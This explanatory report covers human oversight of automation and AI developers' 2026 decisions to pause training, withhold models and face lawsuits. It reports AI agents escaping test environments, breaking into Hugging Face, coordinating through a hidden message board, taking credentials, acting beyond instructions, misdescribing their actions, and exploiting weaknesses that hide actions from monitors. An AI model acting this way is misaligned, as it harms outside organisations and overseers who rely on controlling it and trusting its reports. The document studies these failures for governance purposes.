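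The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision, and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system closely because it rarely fails.

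Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, so reviewing ten minutes of video per operator each week would have taken each supervisor less than three hours. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash, so nobody knows whether a check would have caught her with a phone earlier. Uber knew that operators broke its phone rule, because it had caught 18 of them doing so in the previous year and dismissed nine.

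The division that ran the tests had no safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, but had no safety experience. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and created an independent safety department. It also installed cameras that immediately alert the car and report to a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds. All of these measures were available before the crash. The NTSB thought they began to address the deficiencies. Uber also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour, so a better safety record afterwards would not show which change had worked.

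In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green criticises the NTSB for naming the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. He argues that 72 uneventful trips round the same route had made a loss of vigilance inevitable. This goes too far if he means the operator had no choice, since she decided to watch television at work. But the NTSB itself concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Uber should have expected some of its 254 operators to stop watching the road, even if it could not know which ones.

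### Whether human oversight can hide a bad system

In a 2016 working paper and a 2019 journal article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb blame and protect the reputation of the system and its makers. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and the pilots had to control an aircraft they had seldom flown by hand at that altitude.

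The legal aftermath in Tempe partly fits this description. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged the following year, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and received three years' probation. She had more control than Elish's term implies, because she could have prevented the crash by watching the road. The wholesaler's clerk is a clearer example. If she approves a false invoice after 72 seconds, the record shows her name but not that of the manager who gave her 400 payments a day.

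In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that most rely on people to do things that research suggests they cannot do reliably, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He argues that requiring oversight can make matters worse, because it reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a system it could not otherwise justify. When the system fails, the agency can blame the people who were supposed to supervise it.

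Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. His proposal concerns governments, and companies have no equivalent of democratic review, but a board could ask for the same evidence. For example, before the wholesaler relied on its clerk, it could plant 50 false invoices in her queue and see how many she stopped.

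Human reviewers sometimes catch a system's errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a telephone hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Software gave each report a risk score, but a fault caused it to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and sometimes needed a supervisor's permission to overrule the software.

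Unlike the clerk, these workers could hear the caller and look up the family's records, so they had evidence that did not come from the score. Their success supports keeping people involved when they have such evidence, and is compatible with Green's demand that an organisation test its oversight first. Elish's concern remains even if reviewers perform well, because they will still miss some errors. A company can reduce the unfairness by recording the workload and information each reviewer had, and by also holding the manager who set those conditions responsible.

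### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these conditions into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether people should get credit. Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely.

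For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for some police and border work.

Under Article 26, a company that deploys a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, and report serious incidents. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

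These duties cover most of what reviewers need to be able to intervene, but do less to ensure that they are willing to. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, limits the use of targets or forbids an employer to penalise staff who often disagree with the system. A recruiter with 72 seconds for each of 400 applicants could argue that she lacks the "necessary support". Her employer could reply that she has training, a reject button and written authority to use it. Regulators and courts would have to decide how much time the law implicitly requires.

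Many of the systems in this section would fall outside both articles even in Europe. Software that pays invoices or writes code is not normally high-risk under the Act, and separate vehicle laws govern self-driving cars.

The EU has also postponed these duties, which were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, so an employer that buys recruitment software today may not have to meet these requirements even in 2028.

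## Decisions to halt training or withhold a model

The developer of the payments agent could stop all of the agent's payments by withdrawing it or never releasing it, but would lose much more than the wholesaler's clerk does by stopping a single payment. Several AI developers halted some of their most advanced work in the second half of 2026, and most of what outsiders know about those decisions comes from the companies' own statements.

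To judge a halt, an outsider needs to know what triggered it, who decided, what stopped, what the company gave up, what had to happen before work resumed, and whether anyone independent confirmed the account. The scope is especially easy to misread, because a company that has "paused training" may have stopped only one of three activities, and only for a few of its models. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. The second is reinforcement learning (RL), which improves the pretrained model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good results. The third is inference, which means running models, in this case for staff tests and research.

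### Promises to stop

In 2023, Anthropic made the best-known promise to halt training in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor, if a model reached a certain threshold of ability, the company would stop training it unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. TIME reported that under the new policy the company will delay development only if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

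An Anthropic executive told TIME that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". If a careful developer stops training while careless ones continue, the careless ones will still build models with the same dangerous abilities. A proposal summarised by Fudan University therefore asks leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, under conditions that outsiders can verify.

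Chris Painter of METR told TIME he worried that without the tripwire, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The competitive argument would also have applied in 2023, because Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise, and a promise to stop matters only when a company would prefer to continue. Anthropic never announced a pause under the old policy, so we don't know whether it would have kept the promise.

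OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two levels of dangerous ability. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also revised in 2025, lists putting release or development on hold as a possible response when the available safeguards may not be sufficient.

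Both companies' commitments may depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly announces the change and judges that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind has written that its adoption of the rules may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. OpenAI has since promised more broadly to slow or stop work on systems it finds itself "unable to sufficiently safeguard", but it also decides which safeguards are sufficient.

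### OpenAI's July shutdown

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, more than six weeks after staff had first seen an agent reach the open internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another missed opportunity during those weeks. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out a server that supplied software to the test machines. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the server. The work inadvertently erased the messages that agents had been leaving there for one another. But the response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They let the tests resume, and by 8 July the agents were online again.

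OpenAI had interrupted the agents once before the break-in. It repaired the server and restarted the tests, but the repair did not address the agents' tendency to look for ways out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that training may have strengthened this tendency, because agents sometimes received rewards after using unintended methods.

Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while the models shared a message board, which the company detected only after the hack. But one team had seen some of the messages in May. That is arguably worse than nobody noticing, because the information did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

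OpenAI responded faster once it connected the events. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI's staff to stop the tests. On 20 July, they found evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the attack and told Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

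Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all work using the family of models responsible. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference with the main model and those derived from it. On 29 July, staff found another saved version still in light use and shut it down too.

OpenAI's accounts do not name the person who ordered the shutdown. The technical report describes response teams that reported regularly to executive leadership. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI said it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on new controls, but these briefings do not show that the committee decided anything. OpenAI later promised to review the incident with that committee and its internal Safety Advisory Group after the investigation.

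OpenAI already monitored many other training runs with software that reads a model's written reasoning and actions, but the software did not cover these tests. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from investigating this attack.

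The company also wrote clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Uncertainty is therefore enough reason to pause, and staff don't have to convince others that the danger is real while the agents are still running.

### The August pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for slowing down: the break-in and Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in it. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded from early tests that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* explains that such a model can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems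 on its own.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, and later said it restarted that run on 28 August. Many experiments with Astra also had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure machines, but some continued throughout, as did other research and product work.

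OpenAI has given few figures for the cost. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts' estimates that the computing power for investigating the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the inference it covers. If that inference took up a third of the company's computing power, for example, monitoring would add just under 7% to the total. OpenAI says the delays to its research were also costly but has published no estimate of that cost, which could be by far the largest.

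The pause was also the first serious test of OpenAI's rule for Critical models. OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra, which is consistent with the rule if its new security standards were the safeguards the framework required. But it wrote those standards during the same weeks, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it also planned to rewrite its safety rules. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than a month after the warning. OpenAI seems to have done expensive security work before going ahead because of the rule, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would still have followed the rule if that work had taken a year.

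### The September pause

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had again paused training of its latest models. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites that summer. In one case, the agents found Department of Education access keys. In another, they copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The agencies said they had found either no harm to their systems or no access to private information.

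OpenAI's later account suggests that something other than these incidents triggered the pause, although the order of the announcements points to them. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that it restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. This puts the start of the pause on 20 September, the day a research agent in training reached an outside chatbot. On those dates, OpenAI paused training five days before it told the public, though it may have widened the pause in between.

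Staff took two and a half hours to stop the run in that incident. If the alert belonged to the most severe category, that was about five times as long as the new 30-minute rule allows.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that nobody outside the company could have checked. Before resuming, it set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and mistakes in how staff had set up the company's services. Some agents escaped and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the faults and resumed training, saying that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

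OpenAI had used a related test before restoring an internal model that had misbehaved. It replayed situations in which the model had previously taken unwanted actions, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be low in severity. Tests like these are better than a statement of confidence because a system can fail them. But in both cases OpenAI designed the test and decided what counted as a pass, and an agent might still find a route that is difficult but not impossible.

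The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed. The day before the disclosure, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published findings from a pilot review they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

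By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Rai (2026) mentions in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that an experimental model had accessed an Australian health database in one case. Rai does not give the dates when OpenAI's staff learned of the access and when they told Australia, so the article cannot show how promptly they gave notice. A halt inside the company does not protect an organisation whose passwords an agent has already copied, because the organisation will not know to change them until someone tells it.

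### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company's own researchers had raised the security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports details first published in the Wall Street Journal. In tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately. It also gave up less easily on difficult tasks, which helps to explain these faults. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and the faults. A wholesaler has little use for a payments agent that stops at the first obstacle, but an agent that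 never stops may try to bypass the wholesaler's clerk.

Reports differ on how final the decision was. Beaumont calls it a delay, whereas Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* says the company decided against releasing the model. The second report also suggests that OpenAI gave up less revenue than one might expect, because customers who wanted a new model could still get one from OpenAI. The company was already selling GPT-6 Astra, had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and said more models would follow soon.

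It is also unclear how much risk OpenAI will accept when it releases a model. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The institute and OpenAI ran different tests, so this does not show that the company applied a lower standard when it released Astra. To compare the two decisions, an outsider would need both models' results on the same test and the score at which OpenAI would have refused to release either.

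### Delays at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic and Meta had also reported models escaping from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In August, Anthropic said it had suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He had a reason to mention the delay, because it supports his argument that companies can restrain themselves, but it may still have been a genuine sacrifice.

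Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November, when Dario Amodei wrote that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic wanted to protect its model weights from theft and make its models behave more reliably, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

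The delay will last at least six weeks, and IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* quotes Amodei as saying Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and had separately delayed the full internal use of one model for more testing, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

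Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading US developers are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. But smaller research projects are continuing, and Anthropic was not short of products, having announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The company can also use the same machines to serve customers during the delay, so its computing power need not sit idle.

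Nine months earlier, Anthropic had given up its promise to pause, arguing that stopping alone made little sense. It then delayed alone, when OpenAI had already been training again for two months. The two decisions are compatible, since a company may accept a six-week delay that it chooses itself but refuse to commit to a pause of unknown length. But they weaken the claim that competition leaves a developer no choice.

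Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help build a more powerful one, to give researchers time to examine the new model. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's trial wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants, as one would expect if each extra day hurts the company more when its rivals do not have to wait.

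### Why the companies stopped

The table covers the five halts with the fullest public accounts.

| Halt | Trigger | Who decided | Scope | Cost | Condition for resuming | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Security alert, then a link to the break-in | Not disclosed | The tests, the main model and related models | $4–15 million for computing in the investigation, by outside estimate | Review of each piece of work | METR and Redwood studied the agents' behaviour |
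| OpenAI, August | The break-in and Astra's test results | Not disclosed | RL on models intended for release; the largest run | Monitoring overhead of about 20%; cost of delay not disclosed | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | None reported |
| OpenAI, September | An agent reached an outside chatbot | Not disclosed | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the most capable models | Not disclosed | Fixes after agents tried to break out | None for the fixes |
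| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test results | Not disclosed | Release of one model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None reported |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, by its own account | Amodei announced it; no vote reported | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks; sum not reported | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | None reported |

Technical necessity explains much of OpenAI's July shutdown. Agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, so the company had to rebuild the cluster whatever its directors or shareholders thought. The September pause was also partly necessary, because agents could still reach the internet until OpenAI fixed the faults. But OpenAI stopped far more than the affected run, which it could have stopped alone. Necessity does not explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company could have put it on sale.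 If Anthropic's new secure machines were not ready in November, part of its delay was an ordinary late project.

Staff may also have learned that the danger was greater than they had thought, which means a higher estimate of r in the earlier inequality. Dan Shipper, who runs a media and software company, told Axios that researchers were worried because the problem was more widespread than they had first believed. His account is second-hand, but it fits the pattern at OpenAI, which widened its restrictions as it discovered more.

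Commercial self-interest is a plausible reason for OpenAI to have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work harms the customer, who can then leave. OpenAI would therefore have borne a large share of the harm from a release, and it lost relatively little by waiting. Outsiders bore more of the damage when its agents attacked other organisations, but OpenAI still had to consider its reputation, especially as it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

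The effect of a stock listing is harder to establish, because investors want growth as well as safety. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading. A sceptic can say that it withheld bad news until investors had bought shares, but could also have dismissed an announcement 11 days before the listing as a display of responsibility meant for investors. The timing of the announcement is therefore weak evidence either way. The date of the decision would be more informative. Pretraining was due to begin in November, so Anthropic may well have decided before the listing on 19 November. If it did, investors could compare the decision with the account of its plans in the prospectus.

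Some facts suggest that OpenAI was concerned about lawsuits and regulation. CrowdStrike, the security firm that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, worked for OpenAI's outside lawyers, an arrangement that US companies often use to keep findings confidential if someone sues. However, OpenAI later published a long technical report. Its newsletter *Pacing our model development* shows that it also asked California to require monitoring of advanced models during training and evaluation. OpenAI had just paid to expand its own monitoring, and a company that bears such a cost gains if its competitors have to bear it too.

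The threat from the federal government looked weaker. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump, but he had just said that the country would not be "putting on brakes". The September pause began before the public knew of the incident behind it, so public criticism of the incident cannot have caused the pause, though OpenAI might have expected criticism once the facts came out.

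The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the evidence for internal governance that comes closest to a recorded veto. OpenAI had planned to launch the model, but its researchers raised concerns, the model fell short in tests, and OpenAI did not launch it. This suggests that testing before release affected the outcome, but it does not show whether Jain could have blocked the launch herself or whether Altman agreed with her from the start.

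There is less evidence that the boards played a role. OpenAI's safety committee has the formal power to halt a release, but the company does not attribute a decision to it in any of its accounts of these events. Anthropic's chief executive announced the delay there, and press reports do not mention any involvement by the trust or the board's safety committee. Both bodies may have pressed for caution in private.

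### When a developer cannot take a model back

Withholding a model is also much easier than withdrawing one. If a developer runs the model only on its own machines, it can cut off access in minutes, although its customers may object. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and so many users complained that it restored the older model for paying subscribers within days. Businesses may depend on a model more heavily, especially if they have dismissed the staff who used to do the work. Anthropic normally gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. That notice is reasonable when a model is merely outdated, but a dangerous model would need to be withdrawn much sooner.

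Many customers reach a model through another company's cloud service. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, which rents out models from several developers, Amazon copies a developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter. This protects customers' data from the developer, but it also means that the developer has to ask Amazon to switch off those copies. How fast Amazon must act depends on their contract. A host may also lose revenue by complying, and it may know less than the developer about why the model is dangerous.

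Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot withdraw them from people who have copies. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within weeks somebody had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded and shared them. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it acknowledged that it could not revoke access if someone retrained the models to do harm. A developer can publish a safer version and persuade large websites to stop offering the old one, which may protect ordinary users, but somebody who wants the dangerous version can keep using it.

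A company can struggle to withdraw even a model it has never released, as OpenAI did in July. Its staff took ten days from the first alert to find and shut down the last saved version in use. Agents running on the model had also left stolen credentials and working code on a server. On 19 July, before the shutdown was complete, agents running on a different OpenAI model found that material and used it to regain administrator access. Shutting down the first model alone would not have stopped them.

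## Laws, lawsuits and official powers that change the firm's calculation

In the second half of 2026, AI developers decided for themselves when to halt and restart their systems. In the earlier example, delaying the payments agent would cost its developer $65 million and avoid $100 million of expected harm, of which the developer would have borne only $20 million. Laws, courts and regulators can change a developer's decision in four ways. A court can raise the developer's share of the harm by ordering it to pay for more of what it causes. A reporting law can require it to look for faults and tell officials what it finds, so that executives cannot rely on a convenient guess. A regulator can hold one executive personally responsible for the release, so that she risks more than her bonus. An official with the necessary power can forbid the release, regardless of the developer's own figures.

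### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. It was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Bonta sued both OpenAI's commercial company and the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and whose safety committee can halt a release.

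California makes two claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about how safely it tested its models and letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it affects a community or a considerable number of people, and that the potential harm outweighs the social value of testing unsafely.

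California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also argues that people who rely on internet-connected computers should not have to bear the cost of protection from AI companies' unsafe experiments. In terms of the earlier inequality, Bonta thinks OpenAI's share of the harm is too small.

OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks. The total is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), so the state's investigation produced information that voluntary disclosure had not. California says it got little else, and accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog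 posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, he told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar break-ins. That may be a reason to sue them too, but it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own tests. The case is at an early stage, and no court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported on it.

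OpenAI's liability may depend largely on what it knew before July. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint makers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta likewise says OpenAI "knowingly" developed models without adequate safeguards. State attorneys general had already listed warning signs in their August letter, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), including notes in which an agent explained how to escape OpenAI's restrictions, and earlier tests with disconnected monitoring systems. OpenAI would find it hard to claim ignorance if similar incidents happened after that letter. But if liability depends on knowledge, a company has less to fear from a fault it never looked for, so courts would also need to penalise companies that avoid looking for faults.

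### Penalties and insurance

California is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents and penalised both OpenAI defendants, the total would be at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can also count each misleading statement to a customer. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, based on well over 100,000 communications. If a court found one violation for each of a million customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. Until a judge decides how to count violations, the suit gives other developers little idea of what a similar failure would cost them.

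The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profit from the alleged misconduct. That would reduce what a company gains by pressing ahead, though the profit from testing an unreleased model is hard to estimate. KPBS reports that California wants damages too, although the complaint's title doesn't mention them. Hugging Face would probably have to sue separately to recover its own losses.

The court order Bonta seeks could affect OpenAI more than the money he seeks. A judge could require specific safeguards before OpenAI tests dangerous models, and could punish the company for disobeying. The judge would then have to decide what counts as a safe test, which OpenAI's engineers have struggled to do.

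Insurance normally weakens the effect of liability, because the insurer pays. That effect would be weaker here, because California law forbids insurers to pay penalties or restitution in an unfair competition case brought by the attorney general. Directors are usually better protected. In the Boeing case, for example, their insurers paid the whole settlement. Insurers could in principle demand better controls in return, but the law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, who interviewed people in the US market for directors' insurance, found that insurers rarely monitored how a company behaved after selling it a policy.

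Some insurers have begun to exclude claims related to AI. In 2025, W. R. Berkley drafted a broad exclusion for directors' policies that removes cover for claims arising from the use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard wordings for US insurers, offered exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to use these clauses, so their existence does not show how many companies have lost cover. An exclusion makes a large company bear more of the cost of the harm it causes, but victims of a small company may receive less compensation.

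### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary Code of Practice describes in detail how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but both still have to obey the Act.

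| Rules | Whom they cover | What developers must report or have checked | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model evaluations, risk assessments and serious incidents; the Code also asks for outside evaluation in many cases | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
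| California SB 53 | Mainly developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | A published safety framework, risks from internal use, and critical incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, on thresholds close to California's | A published safety framework, and incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

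Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring safety audits in a bill, SB 315. Crowell & Moring say Congress is considering similar ideas in the FRONTIER Act, including outside evaluation and stronger corporate governance. California also passed two laws in September 2026 on who may verify AI systems and how independent those verifiers must be. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), state officials now recommend requiring independent testing during training, development and deployment.

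SB 53 lets companies set much of the standard they must meet. According to a California Assembly analysis, a large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was therefore also an accusation that OpenAI had broken state law. OpenAI said its framework was unclear on the point, but Nathan Calvin of Encode replied, in a post quoted by Fortune, that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". A law that enforces companies' own promises can encourage them to promise less, because a company with a vague framework has fewer promises to break.

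The definition of an incident also leaves a large gap. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The law generally counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures somebody. The EU Code calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if nobody is hurt. But the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they go on the market, and the July agents were running on experimental models.

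SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The California Legislature exempted these assessments and reports of critical incidents from public records law. Companies may be more candid in confidential reports, but customers and investors cannot react to dangers they never hear about, so officials have to apply the pressure. The state's November recommendations would shorten the usual deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours.

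A company can report to the government without its own directors seeing the report. The EU Code addresses this by asking companies to decide who oversees systemic risk, who manages it and who checks that the controls work. It suggests that a board committee could oversee the risk.

### Whether compulsory checks work

Some of the best evidence on compulsory audits comes from financial accounts. From 2004, US companies with at least $75 million of publicly traded shares had to assess their financial controls and have an auditor check them. The economist Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below that threshold. Companies above it reported profits more cautiously, which suggests that the checks changed what managers did. The audits also cost a lot and lowered the market value of the smaller companies required to have them.

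Inspections can also prevent physical harm. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared California workplaces that safety inspectors had chosen at random with similar ones they had not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. Because the selection was random, the difference is unlikely to be due to inspected workplaces having more careful employers to begin with.

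Both results give good reason to expect AI audits to change firms' conduct where auditors know what to look for. An inspector can recognise an unguarded saw, and accountants have rules for recording a sale. Nobody has an equally reliable test of whether an AI agent will try to escape, so the evidence applies better to audits of simpler matters, such as whether monitoring was switched on or whether somebody approved the removal of a safeguard.

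### Holding one executive responsible

In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users and named Sam Altman personally. Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General alleges that Altman and the company put speed and profit ahead of users' safety and ignored experts' warnings. California's suit over the cyberattacks names no executive, though the state could add defendants later.

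A fine after a disaster may be too unlikely to change an executive's mind. Suppose the head of product at the payments developer loses a $1 million bonus if she delays the release, and the delay would cut the chance of a serious failure by two percentage points. Even if she were certain to pay a $5 million fine after a failure, the delay would reduce her expected fine by only $100,000. A regulator would influence her more by requiring her to show that she had taken reasonable precautions and penalising her for skipping them, whether or not a failure followed.

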